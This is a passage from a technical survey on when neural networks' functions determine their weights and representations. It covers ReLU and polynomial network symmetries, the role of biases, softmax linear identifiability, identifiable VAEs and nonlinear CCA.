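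K-means clustering on the same leading components also found groups such as past-tense verbs and numbers. K-means uses only the distances between words, which don't change if we rotate the components. The components' success in capturing grammar is therefore evidence for the subspace they span, but much weaker evidence for the individual axes.

The GPT-2 test doesn't check the factorization. The centred table was too large to decompose, so Zhao and Thrampoulidis took the SVD of the model's own weights and found interpretable groups. Those groups could exist even if GPT-2 had factorized a different table. GPT-2 also violates the assumption about size, since its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and its latent vectors have at most 1,600 entries. Zhao and Thrampoulidis expect such a model to keep the components with the largest singular values. Their preliminary evidence is a synthetic experiment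 with squared errors, in which the learned singular values approached the largest ones in the data.

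## When the function of a nonlinear network fixes its weights, with and without biases

An activation function such as the ReLU rules out most of the linear maps that a linear autoencoder leaves free, so a nonlinear network may have far fewer equivalent versions than a linear one. At best, the nonlinear network's outputs for all possible inputs determine all its weights and biases, up to a few changes that never affect the output.

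An online notebook entry, *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), records the hunch that nonlinear networks have something like the rotation problem of factor analysis, with continuous families of equivalent weights. For ReLU networks, this hunch is right about units that never switch off, but mostly wrong about units that switch on and off.

### Changes that never affect the output

Reordering a network's hidden units never changes its output. The other changes that preserve the output depend on the activation function. Because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), we can reverse the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together. A layer of ten tanh units therefore has 10! × 2¹⁰ equivalent versions, or about 3.7 billion.

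A ReLU, written σ(t), satisfies σ(λt) = λσ(t) for every positive λ. So we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by λ and divide its outgoing weights by λ without changing the network's function. For example, 3σ(2x + 4) and 6σ(x + 2) are the same function. A negative λ doesn't work, because σ(−t) is active where σ(t) is zero. In this section, a ReLU network is identifiable if every network with the same architecture and function differs from it only by reordering and positive rescaling of hidden units.

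The first uniqueness theorems concerned tanh and similar activation functions. Sussmann (1992) covered networks with one hidden layer and no superfluous units, and Fefferman (1994) covered deep networks. According to *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023), Fefferman showed that, under a few generic conditions, two deep tanh networks with the same function have the same architecture, and the same weights up to reordering and sign flips. Those proofs use the smoothness of tanh, while the proofs for ReLU networks use the corner in the ReLU function.

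### How kinks reveal the units

Take a network with one hidden layer and a single output:

f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ) + c.

Unit i switches on where wᵢ·x + bᵢ crosses zero, which is a line when there are two inputs and a hyperplane when there are more. The function is linear everywhere else, so its kinks show where the units switch. The position of a kink gives wᵢ and bᵢ up to a common factor. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) derive in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that the change in slope across the kink equals vᵢ‖wᵢ‖. If we use the rescaling freedom to set ‖wᵢ‖ = 1, this change equals vᵢ.

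A kink doesn't determine the side on which its unit is active. The functions vσ(z) and vσ(−z) have the same kink with the same change in slope, and they differ by vz, which is affine, so the side has to be determined from the affine part of f.

Suppose a function of one input has slope −2 to the left of −1, slope 0 between −1 and 1, and slope 3 to the right of 1. Its slope changes by 2 at the first kink and by 3 at the second. A unit that is active on the left contributes minus its slope change to the slope at the far left, so that slope could be 0, −2, −3 or −5, depending on which units are active there. It is −2, so only the first kink's unit is active on the left, and the units must be 2σ(−x − 1) and 3σ(x − 1).

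The method fails when two choices give the same slope. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, give the example

σ(−x) + σ(x − 1) = σ(x) + σ(1 − x) − 1.

The slope changes by 1 at both kinks, so either unit could be the one that is active on the left. In general, reversing a set J of units changes the output by −Σ vᵢ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), summing over J. This change is constant exactly when Σ vᵢwᵢ = 0, and the output bias c can then absorb it.

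Stock and Gribonval call a network irreducible if no non-empty set of units satisfies that equation. They call two units twins if their weights and biases are proportional, so both have the same kink. Different output weights on twins can give the same function, since 2σ(z) + 3σ(z) equals σ(z) + 4σ(z). They prove that a network with one hidden layer is identifiable from its values on some bounded region if and only if it is irreducible and has no twins.

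Knowing the function only on a bounded region can leave the weights undetermined. The function |x| = σ(x) + σ(−x) comes from two twins, and Stock and Gribonval show that its values on the whole line determine the weights. But for x between −1 and 1 it also equals 2σ(x) + σ(1 − x) − 1. The second unit here has its kink at 1, the edge of the region, so the function's values inside the region don't reveal it.

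### Three weight vectors that sum to zero

A set of units that satisfies Σ vᵢwᵢ = 0 can change the representation drastically. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example with two inputs and three units:

f(x) = σ(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + σ(−x₁ − 1) + σ(−x₂ − 1) − 6.

The weight vectors are (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which sum to zero. Reversing all three units and changing the output bias to −10 gives

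g(x) = σ(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + σ(x₁ + 1) + σ(x₂ + 1) − 10.

Since σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, the difference f − g is the sum of the three weighted sums plus 4:

(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + (−x₁ − 1) + (−x₂ − 1) + 4 = 0.

| Input | Representation in f | Representation in g | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 3) | −3 |
| (3, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 1) | −5 |
| (0, 3) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 4) | −5 |

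The last two inputs have the same representation in f but different representations in g. The inputs (−3, −3) and (−4, −2) have the same representation in g but different ones in f. So no function, not even a nonlinear one, converts either representation into the other. This ambiguity is worse than the rotations and linear maps of the earlier sections, which preserve the information in the representation.

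Such coincidences are rare. Ramakrishnan proves that identifiable one-hidden-layer networks are dense, so an arbitrarily small change to the weights and biases is enough to reach one. Apart from obvious redundancies such as unused or duplicated units, the identity σ(z) − σ(−z) = z is the only source of extra symmetries. The example still mattered for the theory because it met geometric conditions that were sufficient for identifiability according to an earlier lemma in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023).

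### Removing the biases

Without biases, the kink of every unit in the first hidden layer passes through the origin, because wᵢ·x = 0 there. The output also scales with the input. If x becomes λx for a positive λ, every weighted sum in the first layer is multiplied by λ, and so is every ReLU output, every weighted sum in the second layer, and so on to the end:

f(λx) = λf(x).

A bias-free ReLU network of any depth is therefore completely determined by its values on a small sphere around the origin.

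Without biases, the function of a network with a single input does not determine its weights. All the kinks coincide at zero, so a hidden layer of 100 units computes a function with only two free parameters, its slopes on either side of zero. With two or more inputs, the kinks of different units normally lie on different hyperplanes, so the argument of the last two sections applies, and almost every bias-free network with one hidden layer is identifiable.

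Removing biases can even help. On the interval from −1 to 1, |x| had an alternative version because a unit could move its kink out of sight. Without biases, the kink stays at zero, and σ(x) + σ(−x) is the only way to write |x| with two units, up to reordering and rescaling. Stock and Gribonval treat the absence of biases as one of several parameter restrictions, and they show what happens when only the output bias is missing. For any t,

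x = σ(x − t) − σ(t − x) + t,

so two units and an output bias can produce the identity function in infinitely many ways. Setting the output bias to zero forces t = 0 and makes the weights identifiable.

One might conclude that each bias removed makes the weights easier to identify. The reversal of a set J of units is a counterexample:

| Biases in the network | When reversing J can leave the output unchanged |
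|---|---|
| Hidden and output | Σ vᵢwᵢ = 0 |
| Hidden only | Σ vᵢwᵢ = 0 and Σ vᵢbᵢ = 0 |
| None | Σ vᵢwᵢ = 0 |

In Ramakrishnan's example, the hidden biases sum to −4. Without an output bias to make up for this, the original and reversed networks would differ by 4 everywhere, and an observer could tell them apart. If the hidden biases go too, the ambiguity returns:

σ(x₁ + x₂) + σ(−x₁) + σ(−x₂) = σ(−x₁ − x₂) + σ(x₁) + σ(x₂).

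At the input (3, 2), the left side is 5 + 0 + 0 and the right side is 0 + 3 + 2.

### Deep ReLU networks

A unit in the second hidden layer receives an input that already has kinks. In input space, its own kink is a chain of straight pieces that changes direction where it crosses the kink of a first-layer unit. The first-layer kink runs straight through the crossing, so anyone who has mapped the kinks can tell which of two crossing units belongs to the earlier layer. In 2020, Rolnick and Kording turned this idea into a procedure for reconstructing deep networks. It requires each unit's kink to cross the kinks of all units in the neighbouring layers, and all these crossings to be visible in the output.

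Grillo and Montúfar ask which architectures have any identifiable weights at all. Their main theorem, from May 2026, covers fully connected ReLU networks of any depth that have biases and at least two entries in the input and in each hidden layer. Every such architecture has a non-empty open set of weights and biases at which the network is identifiable. "Open" means that the network stays identifiable after any sufficiently small change to these settings, so they occupy a positive volume. The "most" in the paper's title refers to architectures, and the theorem doesn't establish that most settings of the weights are identifiable.

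Earlier results, including Phuong and Lampert's from 2020, covered fewer architectures or ruled out fewer alternatives. The table follows Grillo and Montúfar's reading of the earlier proofs. "Generic" means almost all settings, excluding those with special coincidences such as Ramakrishnan's.

| Result | Widths of the input and hidden layers | Alternatives ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Phuong and Lampert | At least two and never increasing | Generic settings |
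| Grigsby and colleagues | At least two, with no hidden layer narrower than the input | Settings that meet the same geometric conditions |
| Grillo and Montúfar | At least two | All settings |

The new theorem covers a network with three inputs, hidden layers of 5, 2 and 4 units, and one output. Neither earlier result does, because the network's widths go up as well as down and one layer is narrower than the input.

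The proof first builds a network, layer by layer, in which all the required crossings occur and stay visible. It then shows that every generic network with the same function has the same crossings, so Rolnick and Kording's reconstruction applies to all of them. A condition on the ranks of products of weight matrices excludes reversals like Ramakrishnan's. Finally, the proof compares dimensions. The non-generic settings produce too small a family of functions to match a whole open set, so there remains an open set on which they match none.

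The theorem also gives the number of independent directions in which the function of such an architecture can vary. It equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit has one rescaling that leaves the function unchanged. The network in the example has 49 parameters and 11 hidden units, so its function can vary in 38 independent directions.

The theorem doesn't settle the case of deep networks without biases. Settings with all biases at zero have no volume in the full parameter space, so an open set of identifiable settings need not contain any of them. The proof also can't simply be repeated for these networks, because it normally requires the kinks of a later layer to avoid the corners where earlier kinks meet, and without biases all the kinks meet at the origin.

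### Units that never switch off

Grillo and Montúfar also prove that one architecture can have both identifiable and non-identifiable settings. This happens in networks with at least two hidden layers, at least two entries in every layer including the output, and at least four units in the last hidden layer. These networks have a second open set of settings in which no unit is superfluous, yet a continuous family of other weights gives the same function.

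The cause is a pair of units without kinks. Let a₁ and a₂ be the outputs of a ReLU layer, which are never negative, and let two units in the next layer compute

u = σ(2a₁ + a₂ + 1) and v = σ(a₁ + 2a₂ + 1).

Both weighted sums are always positive, so the ReLU does nothing. We can replace u by u + 0.1v, which has the positive weights 2.1 and 1.2 and the bias 1.1, and the next layer can compensate:

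pu + qv = p(u + 0.1v) + (q − 0.1p)v.

The same indeterminacy occurs in a linear autoencoder, but here it arises inside a ReLU network. Biases add a further freedom that requires only one such unit, whose bias can rise by any amount if the next layer's biases offset the shift. Removing all biases from the network eliminates the freedom to shift but not the freedom to mix.

Such units are rarer when the layer that feeds them is wider. If a unit's incoming weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that none is negative is 1 in 4 with two weights and about 1 in a million with twenty. This may partly explain a result from Grigsby and colleagues, who estimated the number of independent directions in randomly initialised networks. Their estimates indicate that the probability of having only the standard symmetries rises towards 1 as width and input dimension increase, but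 falls towards 0 as depth increases.

Depth also gives ReLU networks symmetries that can span many layers, whereas every symmetry of a tanh network acts within one pair of adjacent layers (*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, 2026). The paper derives the full set of ReLU symmetries from a correspondence with Łukasiewicz logic, whose truth values range from 0 to 1.

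Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar study the smallest deep case, with two hidden layers and an output layer, in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*. They show that a first-layer kink is the same for all generic parameters that compute the same function if at least one second-layer unit is active somewhere along it. If all the second-layer units are off along the entire kink, it does not appear in the output and may be able to move without changing the function. They also construct networks in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable by itself but the whole network is not, so checking a ReLU network two layers at a time is not enough to show that it is identifiable.

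### Polynomial networks and tensors

Checking layers in pairs works much better for networks whose activation function is a power, φ(t) = tʳ. Statisticians and algebraists already knew another form of the problem of identifying such a network's weights. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) use this connection in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* to prove uniqueness for a wide range of architectures.

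Their running example has three inputs, two hidden units, two outputs, no biases and r = 2. If a₁ and a₂ are the incoming weight vectors of the units and b₁ and b₂ their outgoing ones, the network computes

p(x) = b₁(a₁·x)² + b₂(a₂·x)².

Expanding the squares gives, for each output i, a coefficient for every product xⱼxₖ. These coefficients form a 2 × 3 × 3 array, or tensor:

Tᵢⱼₖ = b₁ᵢa₁ⱼa₁ₖ + b₂ᵢa₂ⱼa₂ₖ.

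Each hidden unit contributes one term to T, and every entry of that term is a product of one number from b and two from a. This term is a rank-one tensor, the analogue of σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ in an SVD. The function determines T, so finding the weights means splitting T into as few rank-one terms as possible. If the activation has degree r, T has r + 1 indices instead of three.

The number of indices matters, because matrices and tensors behave differently. A matrix has infinitely many splittings into rank-one terms, and the SVD picks one by requiring perpendicular vectors. A tensor with three or more indices often has only one splitting, without any such requirement. To see why, first take a network with a single output:

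x₁² + x₂² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)².

If a network's only output is x₁² + x₂², we can't tell whether its two units compute x₁² and x₂² or (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)², which is the rotation problem again. If the same units also produce a second output, x₁² + 3x₂², they can't be a rotated pair that mixes x₁ and x₂, because any weighted sum of such a pair that gives x₁² and x₂² different coefficients also contains the product x₁x₂. Two outputs that weight the units differently therefore fix the axes.

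Kruskal's theorem from tensor algebra gives a general condition. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest k such that every choice of k columns is linearly independent. It can be lower than the ordinary rank. The columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0) have rank 2 but Kruskal rank 1, because the first and third are proportional. Let k₁ be the Kruskal rank of the matrix whose columns are the incoming weight vectors of the d₁ hidden units, and k₂ that of the matrix of outgoing ones. With k₁ at least 2 and k₂ at least 1, the weights are unique up to reordering and rescaling if

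r ≥ (2d₁ − k₂)/(k₁ − 1).

The more the units differ in their incoming and outgoing weights, the lower the degree can be. For almost all weights, the Kruskal rank is as large as the size of the matrix allows. With d₀ inputs and d₂ outputs, the condition then depends only on the architecture:

r ≥ (2d₁ − min(d₂, d₁))/(min(d₁, d₀) − 1).

| Inputs, hidden units, outputs | Degree the formula requires | Result for r = 2 |
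|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2 | (4 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 2 | Identifiable for almost all weights |
| 3, 2, 1 | (4 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 3 | Not identifiable |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an architecture that misses it may still be identifiable. The rotation above shows that the architecture in the second row is not. Raising the degree to 3 makes that architecture identifiable, much as ICA resolves a rotation by using more than variances and correlations. Identifiability also limits the width. With two inputs and r = 2, there are only three products, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², so the squares of four hidden units are always linearly dependent, and adding outputs can't make the weights unique.

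For deep networks, Usevich and colleagues prove that it is enough to check each pair of consecutive layers, taking the number of inputs to a pair as the smallest width up to that point, since a narrow early layer limits what later layers receive. If every pair passes, then for almost all weights only finitely many essentially different networks have the same function. Degree 2 therefore suffices whenever the widths never increase and stay at 2 or more. A single output is also allowed, but the last activation then needs degree 3. Degree 2 can also suffice for networks that widen moderately after a bottleneck. For example, after a bottleneck of 4 units, the later hidden layers can have up to 6 units each, but a layer of more than 10 units directly after the bottleneck would need a higher degree. For any widths of at least 2, a degree of 2d − 1 in each layer of d units is enough.

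Usevich and colleagues only conjecture that "finitely many" can be strengthened to "one" for almost all weights. Uniqueness can fail for special weights. In their example, two networks both output (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)², but the first hidden layer computes x₁² and x₂² in one network and (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)² in the other. Each pair of layers is unique by itself in both networks, yet the first-layer weights differ by a rotation of 45 degrees and a change of scale.

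Usevich and colleagues handle biases by adding an input that always equals 1 and turning each bias into a weight on it. For example, (x + 2)² becomes (x + 2z)² with z = 1. They also add a unit to each hidden layer to carry the 1 forward, which works because 1ʳ = 1. A network with widths 3, 2, 2 and biases becomes a bias-free network with widths 4, 3, 2. Some weights in this new network must be exactly 0 or 1, so a result that holds for almost all weights might not apply to it. They therefore prove separately that, with one hidden layer, if the larger bias-free architecture is identifiable, the original with biases is too. The formula for the enlarged widths gives (6 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 2, so the running example is still identifiable with biases.

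As with ReLU networks, biases are essential when the network has only one input. Without them, every hidden unit computes a multiple of xʳ, so two units cannot be separated at any degree r. Adding biases makes a network with two hidden units and one output identifiable for every degree from 5 upwards.

### What identified weights imply for the representation

If a ReLU network is identifiable, any other network with the same architecture and exactly the same function has the same hidden units, apart from their order and positive scale. Rotating its representation or mixing its units would therefore change the function. This is the strongest kind of result in the table of indeterminacies at the start. It comes from the activation function and requires no assumption about the data. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues argue that interpreting a layer is more meaningful when the parameters are unique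 in this way.

The architecture has to be the same because a wider network can always compute the same function in other ways. It can include units that the next layer doesn't use, like the entries that Sevetlidis appended, or split one unit into two identical ones. For polynomial networks, Usevich and colleagues prove that adding one unit to any hidden layer creates infinitely many ways to represent the original function.

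Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give conditions under which two deep ReLU networks that agree on part of the input space must have equivalent weights, and therefore agree everywhere. The agreement must be exact, because networks with nearly equal functions can have very different weights. The paper cites an earlier result that a sequence of networks can approach the zero function while every set of weights that produces those networks grows without limit.

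A small change to Ramakrishnan's example shows the same problem. If the first weight vector is (1.01, 1) instead of (1, 1), the three vectors no longer sum to zero, and the values of the function over the whole plane determine the weights. Reversing the three units, with the same change of output bias as before, now changes the output by 0.01x₁. For x₁ between −10 and 10, this change is at most 0.1 in size, and measurement noise or an imperfect fit could easily hide it. But the two representations still differ almost exactly as in the table.

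## The view that the data and the training task fix the representation

The uniqueness results for nonlinear networks depend on the activation function and apply only to networks with the same architecture. A rival view is that the training task mostly determines the representation. The encoder can then be arbitrarily flexible, because a head that must predict many different labels leaves little freedom in the representation it receives. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved the central theorem in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. If two networks with linear softmax heads predict the same probabilities, and the labels are varied enough, their representations differ only by an invertible linear map.

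### From equal probabilities to a linear map

Let h(x) be a representation with k entries and v(y) the head's weight vector for label y. Without biases, the softmax probability P(y | x) is exp(h(x)·v(y)) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all labels. Suppose a second network, with h′ and v′, predicts the same probabilities for every input. Choose a reference label y₀ and divide P(y | x) by P(y₀ | x). The sum is the same for both labels, so it cancels. Taking logarithms gives the log odds of y against y₀, which must agree in the two networks:

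(v(y) − v(y₀))·h(x) = (v′(y) − v′(y₀))·h′(x).

This is one equation, and h′(x) has k unknown entries. So choose k more labels, y₁ to yₖ, and let the differences v(yᵢ) − v(y₀) be the columns of a k × k matrix D. With D′ defined in the same way for the second network, the k equations become

Dᵀh(x) = D′ᵀh′(x).

If D′ is invertible, then

h′(x) = Th(x), with T = (D′ᵀ)⁻¹Dᵀ,

and T is invertible if D is. The matrices D and D′ depend only on the labels, so the same T works for every input. The proof makes no use of how the network computes h, so the encoder can have any depth and any activation function. It also makes no assumption about how strongly inputs and labels depend on each other, unlike the approximation that leads to the canonical dependence matrix.

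The theorem limits how much two representations can differ, but they may differ by less. For example, if the head receives the outputs of ReLU units, many linear maps are ruled out because they would produce negative entries.

Roeder and colleagues also conclude that the label vectors v(y) are unique up to a linear map. This is slightly too strong, because they are unique only up to an affine map, even without biases. Adding the same vector c to every v(y) adds h(x)·c to every score for an input x, which leaves the softmax output unchanged.

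### What the output biases add

With a bias b(y) for each label, the log odds gain the term b(y) − b(y₀). Let β be the vector of these differences for y₁ to yₖ. The equations become

Dᵀh(x) + β = D′ᵀh′(x) + β′,

h′(x) = Th(x) + t, with t = (D′ᵀ)⁻¹(β − β′).

The map is now affine. Setting all biases to zero removes the translation t but does not restrict T, so every rotation and stretch remains possible.

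For example, two networks might each have three labels and two latent entries. The first has label vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and no biases, so its representation equals the log odds of the second and third labels against the first. The second has label vectors (0, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 1).

| | Input with log odds 3 and 1 | Input with log odds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First network | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
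| Second network, no biases | (2, −1) | (−1, 3) |
| Second network, biases 0, 1 and 2 | (3, −4) | (0, 0) |

All three versions make the same predictions. The biases move both representations of the second network by the same vector, (1, −3).

Roeder and colleagues treat biases much as Xu and Zheng do, as weights on an extra latent entry that always equals 1. A linear map of this longer vector can add multiples of that entry to the others, so "linear" in their theorem includes translations whenever the head has biases.

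The same thing can happen in a network with no biases in its head, if some weighted sum of the latent entries has the same non-zero value for every input. GPT-2's head, for example, has no biases, but the normalisation step just before it keeps one weighted sum of the entries constant. Deleting the bias terms from a head therefore rules out translations only if the representation has no such constant sum.

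### How many labels are enough

The requirement that D and D′ be invertible is called the diversity condition. It needs at least k + 1 labels, with weight vectors that spread out in all k directions. This condition is also why the theorem doesn't contradict Sevetlidis's argument that predictions don't determine the representation. When Sevetlidis appends an entry that the head ignores, every label's weight vector has a zero in that position. D′ then has a row of zeros and isn't invertible, so the theorem doesn't apply.

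Roeder and colleagues consider the condition mild because randomly initialised label vectors satisfy it with probability 1, but this doesn't show that the vectors still satisfy it after training. However, checking one trained network can be enough to show that the condition holds for every other network with k latent entries and the same predictions. If the trained network's D is invertible and its representation spans all k dimensions, its log odds span k dimensions too. Any other such network must produce the same log odds from D′ᵀh′(x), which is possible only if D′ is invertible.

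Many classifiers have too few labels for their predictions to determine the whole representation, because K labels determine at most K − 1 directions of it. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, which is enough for a vision transformer with 768 latent entries but not for a ResNet-50 with 2,048. A classifier that only decides whether a face is smiling has two labels, so its predictions determine one number per image, the log odds. Language models such as GPT-2 don't have this shortage, since they have far more tokens than latent entries.

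Contrastive training can provide even more labels. In contrastive predictive coding, for instance, the network receives one patch of an image and has to pick out another patch of the same image from a set of distractors. Each candidate patch acts as a label, and a second network computes its vector.

### The original experiments

Roeder and colleagues tested the theorem on models then in use. In a simulation that satisfied all the assumptions, two networks, each with two latent entries, learned to assign points in a plane to 18 classes. After about 4,000 training steps, their representations were almost perfectly linearly related, as measured by CCA.

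They then trained pairs of contrastive networks with 64 latent entries on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The representations became more linearly similar with longer training, more data, and wider hidden layers, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 units. This suggests that networks approach the theorem's conclusion as they come closer to its ideal of unlimited data and perfect training.

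The last experiment compared the four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. Representations from the last layer, the only one the theorem covers, were much more correlated across models than those from three earlier layers. This agrees with the theorem but doesn't test it directly, because the four models have different widths and make different predictions. The measure also used only the leading principal components of each representation. A linear map can stretch a minor direction into a leading one, so two representations can score low even if they are exact linear maps of each other.

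### From agreement between networks to the true variables

Two networks can learn matching representations that both mix the variables behind the data. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* that Roeder's theorem relates one learned representation to another, not to those variables. They establish that second relation by adding assumptions about how the data arose.

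In their model, each image comes from a latent vector z of length 1, through a continuous function that never maps two vectors to the same image. Each class c has a unit vector m_c, and the latent vectors of that class cluster around it with density proportional to exp(κm_c·z). This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a Gaussian confined to the surface of a sphere, and a larger κ means tighter clusters. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

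P(c | x) = exp(κm_c·z) / Σ exp(κm_j·z), summing over all classes j.

This is a softmax head without biases, applied to the true variables. A network that minimises the cross-entropy loss predicts exactly these probabilities. Roeder's argument therefore applies to the true z and the learned representation, and the learned representation must be a linear map of the true z, provided that the differences between the class vectors span the whole latent space.

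The assumption of equal class frequencies matters because the head has no biases. If class c has frequency π_c, the score κm_c·z gains the term log π_c. A bias could supply this term, but a bias-free head of the same width generally can't when there are many classes.

Reizinger and colleagues first prove a version in which each training image is its own class and altered copies of it share its label. In this version, requiring the head's weight vectors to have length 1 narrows the linear map to a rotation and an overall scale, so the result depends on both a parameter restriction and an assumption about the data.

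They used simulations to test the result for ordinary classification. The standard setting has five latent variables, 100 classes and κ = 10. Each score is the share of variance in the true latent variables that a linear map of the learned representation explains.

| Change to the standard setting | R² |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| 10 latent variables | 97.2% |
| 20 latent variables | 82.1% |
| 10 classes | 97.5% |
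| κ = 50 | 65.5% |
| Normal distribution around each class vector | 99.6% |
| Laplace distribution around each class vector | 85.4% |

The worst score comes from a setting that satisfies the assumptions, while a setting that violates them gives an almost perfect score. With κ = 50, the samples cluster tightly around the class vectors and leave much of the sphere nearly empty. The theorem guarantees recovery at the exact optimum, but a finite sample may contain too little information to get near that optimum.

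Reizinger and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise objects in standard collections of rendered and photographed objects, then used a linear map to decode the objects' other properties. For a convolutional network, the correlation between true and decoded values ranged from 0.71 to 0.99, compared with 0.04 to 0.92 for decoding from the raw pixels.

The theorem can't explain all of this success. One of the collections, dSprites, has only three shapes, and each appears in every position. The probability of "heart" is the same wherever the heart is, so the task doesn't require the network to encode position. The networks also had 512 latent entries, far more than three labels can determine. They probably still encode position because training doesn't discard all the information the task doesn't need, as with the baldness information in Sevetlidis's smile classifier.

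Reizinger and colleagues also decoded human annotations of ImageNet photographs, such as whether an object looks darker than usual, and accuracy was significantly above the 50% chance level for most of them. This result is much weaker than recovering a variable up to a linear map, and they accept that the annotations are probably not the true latent variables.

### An additional observed variable

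Generative models have no labels to predict, but the same subtraction works if the researcher observes a second variable u alongside each data point, such as a class label or the time of a recording. Khemakhem and colleagues use this in their identifiable VAE. The decoder f can be any function that never maps two latent vectors to the same output. The latent variables must be independent once u is known, and u must affect their distributions. In the simplest case, each has the density

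p(zᵢ | u) = aᵢ(zᵢ) exp(τᵢ(zᵢ)λᵢ(u) − cᵢ(u)).

The function τᵢ determines which feature of zᵢ responds to u, λᵢ determines how strongly, and cᵢ makes the density integrate to 1.

Leave out the noise and compare the density of the same x under two values of u. The decoder stretches space by the same factor in both cases, so this factor cancels, and so does aᵢ:

log p(x | u) − log p(x | u₀) = Σᵢ τᵢ(zᵢ)(λᵢ(u) − λᵢ(u₀)) − c(u) + c(u₀),

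where c(u) is the sum of the cᵢ(u). This has the form of the log odds of a softmax head with biases. The vector τ(z) takes the place of the representation, λ(u) that of the label vectors, and −c(u) that of the biases. With n latent variables and at least n + 1 sufficiently different values of u, two models with the same distribution of data must therefore satisfy

τ′(z′) = Tτ(z) + t.

If u changes only the means of Gaussian latent variables, then τᵢ(zᵢ) is proportional to zᵢ, and the latent variables are determined only up to an affine map. Khemakhem and colleagues show that excluding such cases often reduces T to a permutation, so that each learned entry depends on one true variable.

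Differences in variance between groups of data can rule out a rotation of the variables. Suppose two independent Gaussian variables have variances 1 and 4 in one group and 4 and 1 in another. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives new variables with a covariance of 1.5 in one group and −1.5 in the other, which violates the assumption of independence within groups. If both variances were 1 in every group, the rotated variables would still be independent, so nothing would rule out the rotation, as in factor analysis.

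The main test used synthetic data with known latent variables. The identifiable VAE closely approximated the true joint distribution of data and latent variables, but a non-identifiable baseline did not.

### Mixture priors

In 2022, Kivva and colleagues showed that a model can be identifiable up to an affine map even when u is unobserved. They assume the latent variables follow a mixture of Gaussians, as they would if each data point belonged to one of several hidden groups. The decoder must be piecewise affine, as a ReLU network is, and must map different latent vectors to different outputs.

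The proof uses the fact that the values of a Gaussian mixture's density in any small region determine it everywhere. Within a region where the decoder is affine, the density of the data is a stretched and shifted copy of the mixture's density. If two models give the same data distribution, the density in such a region determines both mixtures, so one must be an affine transformation of the other. Because the decoders are injective, this relation also holds between the individual latent vectors.

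Restricting the decoder to piecewise affine functions avoids the impossibility results for generative models, which allow any decoder. For most mixtures, the transformations that preserve the distribution while scrambling the variables are curved, and a piecewise affine decoder can't undo them. With a single standard Gaussian, rotations also preserve the distribution, and the theorem doesn't rule them out.

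If the variables are independent within each hidden group and their variances change between groups in different proportions, the reasoning about variances applies here too. The affine map can then only reorder, rescale and shift the individual variables.

### Two views of the same variables

Nonlinear CCA uses a second view of each item, such as a greyscale copy of a colour image, instead of labels. It trains one encoder for each view so that their outputs are as correlated as possible. The trained encoders are therefore the most strongly correlated functions of the two views, like those that correspondence analysis finds for the rows and columns of a table. *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA Under Latent Distributional Priors* (Han, Matthes and Shen, 2026) shows when those functions recover the variables behind the data.

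They assume that the views come from two latent vectors, s and s′, through functions that lose no information. The two vectors are jointly Gaussian, with canonical correlations ρ₁ ≥ … ≥ ρ_d strictly between 0 and 1. The encoders are flexible, and each encoder's d outputs must have mean zero and variance 1 and be uncorrelated with each other. Under this whitening constraint, training maximises the sum of the canonical correlations between the two encoders' outputs.

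Both parts of the constraint are needed. Without the zero-mean condition, a constant output would match perfectly across views and take up one entry of the representation, like the trivial component of an uncentred table. If the outputs could be correlated, every entry could be the same function, the most predictable one. The two conditions together leave only a rotation undetermined, as whitening does in ICA.

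The other condition is that the smallest correlation exceed the square of the largest:

ρ_d > ρ₁².

In the canonical coordinates of s and s′, each sᵢ correlates only with sᵢ′, with correlation ρᵢ. For Gaussian variables, the centred squares of sᵢ and sᵢ′ have correlation ρᵢ², the products sᵢsⱼ and sᵢ′sⱼ′ have correlation ρᵢρⱼ, and suitable polynomials of degree r in sᵢ and sᵢ′ have correlation ρᵢʳ. Different pairs are uncorrelated with each other, so nonlinear CCA picks the d pairs with the highest correlations.

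With ρ₁ = 0.9 and ρ₂ = 0.85, the two best functions are s₁ and s₂, because the square of s₁ has a correlation of only 0.81. If ρ₂ is 0.5 instead, the square of s₁ is second best. The next four are polynomials of degree 3 to 6 in s₁, with correlations from 0.73 down to 0.53, so s₂ appears only if the encoders have at least seven outputs.

Han and colleagues prove that if the condition holds, the learned representation is a rotation of the whitened latent vector and, before whitening, an affine map of s. This is a rare case in which a nonlinear network's optimum provably equals a classical linear decomposition, the CCA of the latent variables, even though the data are nonlinear functions of those variables.

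The experiments compared methods that enforce whitening exactly with methods that only encourage it. The simulated data had ten Gaussian latent variables, and the rendered images had seven, including an object's position and the lighting. The scores are for the first view's encoder.

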